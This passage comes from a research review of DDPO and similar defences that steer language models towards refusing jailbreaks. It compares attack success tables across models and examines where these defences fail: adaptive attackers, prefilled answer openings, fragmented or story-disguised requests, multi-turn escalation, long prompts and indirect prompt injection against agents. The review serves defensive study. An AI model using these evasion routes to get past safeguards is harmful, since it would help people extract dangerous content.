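| Zephyr-7B | 33% → 93% | 7% → 17% | 50 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 97% | 30% → 3% | 23 points | 27 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 83% → 100% | 13% → 10% | 20 points | 10 points |

Sharma and colleagues consider two of the five models, Phi and Zephyr, not natively safety-tuned. Both gained by refusing many more harmful requests, though they also refused some more harmless ones. Llama-2 gained almost as much by refusing far fewer harmless requests, and it gained the most of the five on StrongReject. The models with the smallest gains, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, already had the largest refusal gaps.

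As with DDPO, the starting point limits the possible gain. Phi started with a refusal gap of 7 points on JailbreakBench and could have gained 93, while Mistral started at 70 and could have gained only 30. Measured as a share of the possible gain, the weak models' advantage disappears. Sysformer achieved 68% of the possible gain on both weak models, Phi and Zephyr, compared with 67% on Mistral, 76% on Llama-2 and 78% on Llama-3.1. On StrongReject, it achieved 41% and 49% on the two weak models, less than on Llama-2 (67%) and Llama-3.1 (89%).

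Weak models did worse against jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues added examples of six attacks to the training data and then tested 28, including those six. They report these average refusal rates, which don't include Llama-3.1:

| Model | The six attacks used in training | All 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 49% | 48% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 74% | 73% |

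Zephyr and Phi refused only about half of the attack prompts, even for the kinds of attack in their training data, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the main reason for their low scores. Phi refused at most 23% of prompts on its worst quarter of the 28 attacks, while Mistral refused at most 67% on its worst quarter. The averages also conflict with the paper's text, which says every model except Phi refuses almost all jailbreaks.

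The paper gives no matching averages for the undefended models, so these results don't show which model gained most from the jailbreak training. Sysformer left weak models less protected than strong ones, whereas DDPO brought all five of its models to a similar level of protection.

Part of this difference may come from the measurements. Sharma and colleagues count refusals, while Obidov and colleagues count harmful answers. One of the 28 attacks removes all the vowels from the request, and a small model that misunderstands the altered request might neither refuse nor say anything harmful. Sysformer also reads token embeddings instead of a deep hidden state, so it may rely more than DDPO on the frozen model to work out what a disguised request means.

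### Do weak models recognise harm without acting on it?

DDPO may succeed on weak models because they already recognise harmful requests but don't refuse them. The generator would then only have to make that recognition lead to a refusal. Zheng and colleagues proposed the same explanation for written safety prompts, after finding that harmful and harmless questions were largely separate in the hidden states of all eight models they tested.

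Recent work extends the evidence to models without the usual safety training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden states of four pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process.

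Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On kinds of prompts left out of training, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. Probes trained on the chat versions of the same models did only slightly better, at 0.90 to 0.95.

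For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.91 in the pretrained model to 0.95 in the chat version. Yet the pretrained model answered most of the harmful prompts that Nguyen and colleagues gave it. Much of the information that distinguishes harmful requests therefore seems to be present before refusal training.

The probes did much worse on OR-Bench, a benchmark that contains harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Their AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts and missed 19 to 41% of the harmful ones. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. He also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing.

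Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest advantage over the text-only classifier on OR-Bench, at 0.03. It may also be the only one of the four pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests, which suggests they have had at least some alignment training.

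Orgad and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that recognising harm and producing harmful answers are separate abilities. They scored each weight in a model separately for its contribution to harmful answers and to ordinary ones. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones, about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total. Harmful answers under jailbreaks fell sharply, but the models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Damaging the weights for refusal had the reverse effect, leaving the ability to produce harmful answers intact.

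If these abilities depend on different weights, a model could have one but lack the connection to another. But Orgad and colleagues obtained these results mainly on models with alignment training, and found that this training changes a model's internal organisation. In pretrained models, they could not reduce harmful answers as much without also damaging ordinary abilities. A weakly aligned model may therefore differ from a strongly aligned one in its internal organisation as well as in how readily it refuses.

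*HSF* (2024), a study of jailbreak detection from hidden states, also provides direct evidence against the explanation. It found that aligned models separated harmful from harmless requests significantly better than unaligned ones, and that WizardLM-30B-Uncensored lacked this ability. However, the comparison used plots of only the two directions in which the final layer's states vary most. A trained probe might still find information about harm in other directions or earlier layers. The result is a reason to test weakly aligned models individually, but it doesn't prove that they fail to recognise harm.

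DDPO's results are only indirect evidence. The generator's only input is a hidden state, so its success on Openchat suggests that this state contains enough information to distinguish the test prompts. That information might be about harm, or about the topic, wording or format of a jailbreak.

A useful control would be to train a generator to make the model refuse something arbitrary, such as questions about cooking. If the generator learned this as easily as it learns to make the model refuse harmful requests, DDPO's success would not depend on any special recognition of harm. A second test would be to train probes at each model's injection layer, using both plain and disguised requests. If the probes did much worse on Openchat than on Llama-3 but DDPO protected both models equally well, that would be evidence against the proposed explanation.

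### How widely current models differ

The five models in the DDPO experiments date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models still vary enough in alignment for the question to matter. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models and several commercial ones, the newest from late 2025. They sent the commercial models AdvBench requests both plainly and with an attack that starts the model's answer with words agreeing to help.

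| Model | Plain requests | With a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |

On plain requests, all the models look strongly aligned except DeepSeek V3.2 through its text-completion interface. Under attack, the attack success rates range from almost zero to over 80%. Like Vicuna, Gemini 3 Flash refuses nearly every plain request but complies with most disguised or manipulated ones. DeepSeek V3.2 answers 40.6% of plain requests through its text-completion interface and 1.7% through the other, so the interface can matter as much as a system prompt.

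Open-weight models, which are more relevant to DDPO because it requires access to hidden states, vary just as much. The supplied opening raised the attack success rate of Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, in its slow-thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, gave no harmful responses on AdvBench even under the stronger version of this attack.

Neither size nor age reliably predicts how well a model resists attacks. Li and colleagues found no general relation between safety and the number of parameters. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, all from 2025, were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking newer models suggest that resistance still varies widely in 2026.

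Some training seems to make a model easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek produced a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further on text from its own R1 model. On AdvBench, Li and colleagues found that an attack that adds text to the end of the request succeeded 58.6% of the time on this model, compared with 7.9% on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They name Llama 3.1 as the starting point, but DeepSeek says it was the later Llama 3.3, so the retraining may not account for the whole difference. Applying DDPO to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its retrained version would test whether weakly aligned models benefit most better than comparing Openchat with Llama-3 does, because the Llama-3.3 pair shares an architecture and most of its training history. It still would not isolate the effect of safety training, since the retrained model also reasons at much greater length.

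### Testing one model at several stages

The five models that Obidov and colleagues compared come from different developers and differ in training data, size and style as well as alignment. The closest pair is Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, because Vicuna v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but they still differ in size. With only five models, no analysis can separate the effect of weak alignment from the effects of these other differences.

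A controlled experiment would apply DDPO to one model at successive stages of its safety training. Orgad and colleagues used a suitable published series of saved OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, which runs from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning. The comparison should probably start after supervised fine-tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained may be unable to refuse properly or answer helpfully.

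At each stage, researchers would:

1. train several DDPO generators and several fixed prompts of different sizes on the same data;
2. adjust the loss weights until every defence gives the same benign pass rate;
3. optimise new attacks against the undefended model, increasing the number of attempts until half of them succeed;
4. run exactly the same prompts with and without each defence.

The third step starts every version of the model at an attack success rate of 50%, so that a weaker version has no more room to improve than a stronger one. Later checkpoints would need stronger attacks to reach that rate, so the experiment should also test every checkpoint on one common set of attacks. The claim that weakly aligned models benefit most would hold if DDPO's lead over the best fixed prompt were consistently larger on the early checkpoints. If the lead stayed about the same, DDPO might still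 be the better defence, but weak alignment would not be the reason.

The OLMo checkpoints also differ in general ability, because each training stage teaches more than safety. Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the number of safety examples they added to a fixed set of ordinary instructions. Applying DDPO to models trained this way would test it across different amounts of safety training while keeping almost everything else the same.

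## Conditions under which the defence fails

Tests of DDPO and Sysformer have revealed a few weaknesses. Researchers have measured others in similar defences, and some follow from DDPO's design but remain untested.

### Observed: unfamiliar attacks

Sharma and colleagues first trained Sysformer without any jailbreaks. When they disguised the harmful test requests with 16 kinds of attack, Sysformer did about as badly as fixed prompts. Adding examples of six of these attacks to the training data increased refusals, even for attacks not in the training data, but the two weakly aligned models still refused only about half of the jailbreaks.

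Computing a soft prompt from the request is not enough to handle new attacks, because the network that computes it learns to separate the kinds of request in its training data. A harmful request inside a role-play story may resemble neither a plain harmful request nor a harmless one.

Obidov and colleagues trained DDPO on GCG and human-written jailbreaks. Of the seven other types they tested, only plain requests and PAIR differ greatly from this training data, since the rest search for tokens much as GCG does. The table shows total results across all five models.

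| Type of prompt | In the training data? | Succeeded against DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 3 of 1,150 (0.3%) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 13 of 1,150 (1.1%) |
| Five other token-search attacks | No, but related to GCG | 33 of 5,750 (0.6%) |
| Plain requests | No | 14 of 1,150 (1.2%) |
| PAIR | No | 24 of 1,150 (2.1%) |

The PAIR result is the best evidence that DDPO generalises, because PAIR succeeded 73 to 97% of the time when the three weaker models had no defence. However, PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language, so they may closely resemble the human-written jailbreaks in the training data. Obidov and colleagues describe attacks that use ciphers or less common languages, but their nine test types include neither.

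The small rise in successful plain requests on Llama-3, from 1.29% without DDPO to 2.61% (six of 230) with it, could be due to chance. The 1.29% is consistent with four successes in 309 prompts. If those counts are right, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if DDPO had no effect.

The comparison with the three published fixed prompts is more worrying. Each of them blocked all 230 plain requests on Llama-3, while DDPO failed on six. If the four defences were equally good, all six failures would fall to DDPO only about once in 4,000 times. This calculation is weakened because Llama-3 was picked after the fact as the worst of five models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

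The training data may explain why the defence fails on plain harmful requests. Obidov and colleagues describe such requests as unseen in training, so the generator's harmful examples were apparently all jailbreaks. The generator could have learned to treat plain wording as a sign of a harmless request. Adding plain harmful requests to the training data would be an easy way to test this.

### Shown for similar defences: attackers who adapt

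*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including Robust Prompt Optimization, succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a prompt-rewriting defence, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know that some defence is present, and those who know its exact rule. DDPO's threat model allows an attacker who knows the language model's weights, but it doesn't mention knowledge of the generator. Obidov and colleagues report no attack designed against the defended model. PAIR normally revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, so it would be a modest adaptive test if those replies came from the defended model, but their paper doesn't specify whether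 they did.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) shows what a fuller test involves. Its system marks the user's text as data and adds a safety reminder before the model answers. The same model then reads its own answer in a separate context, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

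The evaluation used 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench in two tests. The static test used one prepared prompt for each behaviour. In the adaptive test, a second language model had up to ten attempts and could revise its prompt after each failure. The same classifier judged every response. The evaluation also included a measure of refusals of harmless requests, a partial repeat with a new random seed, and a version in which the attacker never saw the model's replies.

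The table shows attack success rates. The self-reminder is a safety instruction after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
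| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good against the static test's prepared prompts, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often against the adaptive attacker. Ranking DDPO and fixed prompts by their results against prepared attacks could be misleading in the same way.

Most of the rise in successful attacks came from having more attempts, not from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 behaviours on Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't. The protection also increased refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

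Repeated attempts give an attacker a better chance of getting past DDPO. If each new prompt had a 2.1% chance of success, PAIR's average rate, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 19%. This probably overstates the effect of repetition alone, because some requests are harder to get through than others. The same calculation gives 64% for the layered defence on Qwen, where the measured rate was 45%. But the 19% estimate also leaves out anything an attacker could gain by designing prompts specifically against the generator.

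An early version of the layered defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful behaviours as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. If DDPO's generator works like a classifier that triggers refusals, the harmful requests it misclassifies would likewise get little protection beyond the model's own safety training, which would hurt weakly aligned models most.

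The layered defence protected Qwen much less than Llama under adaptive attack. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute this to the answer check, which depends on the defended model's own judgement. In the published tests, DDPO brought five very different models to similar attack success rates, but an adaptive attacker might make those rates differ again.

Such a test would take about 100 hours for 300 behaviours on each of DDPO's five models, since attacking one behaviour took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card. Developers with more resources test much more extensively. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of human attacks on a system that protects Anthropic's models. No single jailbreak drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

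A low success rate in an adaptive test is convincing only if the attack had a fair chance of working. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a steering defence for AI agents against an attacker who knows the exact steering direction and strength. In one test, the attack succeeded on 1 of 52 samples, and the defence had also failed on that sample without any optimisation. The paper does not call the defence robust, because the attack targeted a form of output that none of 306 observed compromises used.

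### Shown for similar defences: harm that appears during the answer

DDPO computes its vector before the model writes anything and never updates it, so the generator cannot adjust the vector if a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They found that safety-related words tended to appear at the beginning and end of responses to harmful requests, but rarely in the middle. A jailbroken model might give instructions for hacking into a computer and then add that hacking is illegal. They call this delayed safety awareness.

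An earlier version of the paper, *The Safety Reminder* (2025), suggests two reasons for the delay. Once a model has begun a harmful answer, more harmful text becomes the most likely continuation. Harmful content in an image may also become easier for the model to recognise once the answer has described it. Only the first explanation applies to the text-only models in the DDPO tests, so the delay could be less common in those models.

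Their defence uses a soft prompt of four vectors and works during generation:

1. The model writes 16 tokens.
2. The system temporarily adds the soft prompt after them.
3. A classifier reads the resulting hidden state and estimates the probability of harm.
4. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes it and the model continues.

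Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, each containing a partial answer. The training target was a refusal after a harmful partial answer and the rest of the normal answer after a harmless one. Another loss term made harmful and harmless cases easier for the classifier to tell apart.

The table gives average attack success over six tests, and the share of questions the model refused in an ordinary test of image understanding. The ASTRA defence steers hidden states away from directions associated with attacks.

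| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success | LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions refused | Qwen2-VL-7B, attack success | Qwen2-VL-7B, questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 3.7% |
| Directed Representation Optimization | 62.0% | 2.8% | 43.0% | 1.4% |
| ASTRA | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| SafetyReminder | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 4.1% |

Scores on the image test barely changed, from 27.9 to 28.0 on LLaVA and from 52.3 to 52.6 on Qwen. But ordinary questions are unlikely to trigger the classifier, so these scores are weak evidence of how the defence handles harmless requests that look suspicious.

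SafetyReminder's four vectors are fixed, and only the decision to insert them depends on the text. This is almost the reverse of DDPO, which always inserts a vector but computes a new one for each request. SafetyReminder's results suggest that a fixed soft prompt can work well if it is inserted at the right moment. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model, so it is unclear which is better.

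An ablation on LLaVA is also relevant to the idea that weak models recognise harm without acting on it, because making harm easier to recognise was not enough to make the model refuse. When Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt only to make harm easier to detect in the hidden states, average attack success over four tests was 74.7%, only slightly below the 78.4% without a defence. Adding the training on refusals reduced it to 6.2%.

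With SafetyReminder, the user may see some harmful text before the next check. Longer intervals between checks let more attacks through, while shorter intervals slow the model down.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for the same principle in text-only systems. Their earlier safeguards checked the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers got past the prompt check by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer text. Such attacks often became detectable once the model started to answer. Testing found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries for a classifier that read the answer together with the prompt, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate checks. The combined classifier's rate was less than half as high, but with so few cases a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in four.

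DDPO could do something similar by running its generator again as the answer grows. The generator would first need training on partial answers, because it is currently trained only on hidden states from the end of a request.

### Deduced: conversations and long prompts

Obidov and colleagues report no tests on multi-turn conversations, where an attacker can approach a harmful goal through messages that each look innocent. They also don't explain whether the generator would run again after each message or whether earlier vectors would stay in the sequence. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence for multi-turn conversations, states that defences built for single messages offer little protection there.

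Evidence from a related detector supports this concern. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapts GradSafe, which detects harmful requests from the gradients they produce inside a model. The adapted detector separated human-written attack conversations from artificial harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. When the harmless conversations were real, the AUC fell to 0.76, and a threshold chosen on the artificial data flagged more than 90% of them as unsafe. Scoring one message at a time was no better than guessing against a set of automated attacks that escalate gradually.

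DDPO might do better than GradSafe because the last hidden state in a conversation can carry information from the model's replies, whereas GradSafe received only the user's messages. But GradSafe looked almost perfect on the artificial data, which is a reason to test DDPO on real conversations before trusting it in a chat service.

Long prompts are a separate problem because the added vector's share of attention shrinks as the number of tokens grows, and the generator may also receive a poorer signal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One classifier, which uses a learned weighted average over all tokens, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. The long prompts were designed to nearly fill the model's limit of about a million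 tokens.

A redesigned classifier averaged over ten tokens at a time and kept the highest score. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though its training prompts were short, so length is not a fundamental obstacle to detecting attacks from hidden states. But DDPO's generator uses only the last token's hidden state, so it can't search the prompt for the most suspicious passage and relies on earlier layers to have carried the relevant information to that token. The redesigned classifier also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories, so handling long prompts better would not fix every failure.

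The arrangement of the harmful content may matter more than the prompt's length. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models behaved safely 95% of the time when a harmful request appeared word for word in a 64,000-token prompt. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, the rate was 52 to 60%, even without surrounding text. If the model works out the full request only while answering, the hidden state that DDPO reads may contain little sign of harm.

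### Deduced: reasoning models, larger models and agents

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the request and the answer, and DDPO has no published test on such a model. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model by steering its hidden states. This succeeded 39% of the time when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. The written reasoning therefore also affects whether the model refuses.

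These experiments steered the model away from refusing, whereas DDPO has to steer it towards refusing. If the effect is similar in both directions, DDPO could still work, because its vector is present from the start and can influence the reasoning itself. But it may have difficulty just before the answer, when the vector is far back in the sequence and might receive little attention. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal in the hidden states lasted throughout the reasoning but dropped sharply at this point. The drop was small or absent in well-aligned models, so weakly aligned reasoning models might be the hardest for DDPO to protect.

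Some harmful aims may also emerge only during a model's reasoning. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector that reads hidden states before the model writes anything, and its signal remained useful on a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. According to the paper, however, this detector, like every other defence that judges only the prompt, can't detect harm that appears only after extended reasoning.

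The largest model in the DDPO tests has 13 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues stopped at eight billion because training Sysformer on larger models required too much memory. DDPO should be easier to scale than Sysformer, since its training signal passes through only the layers after injection. A model with 16,384 numbers per hidden state would need a generator with only about 17 million parameters. However, it is unclear how well DDPO would work on larger models. They might represent harm more clearly, but they might also understand disguised requests that smaller models misread.

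AI agents that use tools are exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that the agent later reads. DDPO computes its vector from the user's request, so the hidden instruction arrives too late to influence it. Running the generator after every tool result would solve only part of the problem. An instruction to send a file to a particular address can be harmless in one task and theft in another, so the defence would also need to take into account what the user wanted. Mistakes can also do more harm, because an agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone reviews its output.

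### Practical limits

DDPO needs access to hidden states while the model runs, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't install it. The company could still use a written safety prompt or the layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. The model's provider could install DDPO, but its customers would have to rely on the provider's choice of training data and its balance between missed attacks and false refusals.

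Each model also needs its own generator, because hidden states differ between models in size and meaning. A generator trained for Vicuna would not work on Llama-3. For each new model, the developer has to find an injection layer, train a generator and test it. Sharma and colleagues found that the best loss weights for Sysformer varied considerably between models, and DDPO may need similar tuning.

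A defence that adapts to the user's text gives the user some influence over the defence. Sharma and colleagues warn that this could create new vulnerabilities in Sysformer, since a request can change the system prompt that is supposed to control the answer. They consider such attacks difficult because Sysformer reads only token embeddings. DDPO's generator reads a deeper state that reflects the meaning of the whole request, so attacking it may not be as difficult.

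DDPO can't protect a model from someone who runs their own copy, because anyone who downloads open weights can leave out the generator and use the original model. Steering can also suppress the refusals learned in safety training, but that takes deliberate effort, whereas DDPO is absent unless someone installs it. For a weakly aligned open-weight model, DDPO can therefore protect only services whose operators choose to use it.
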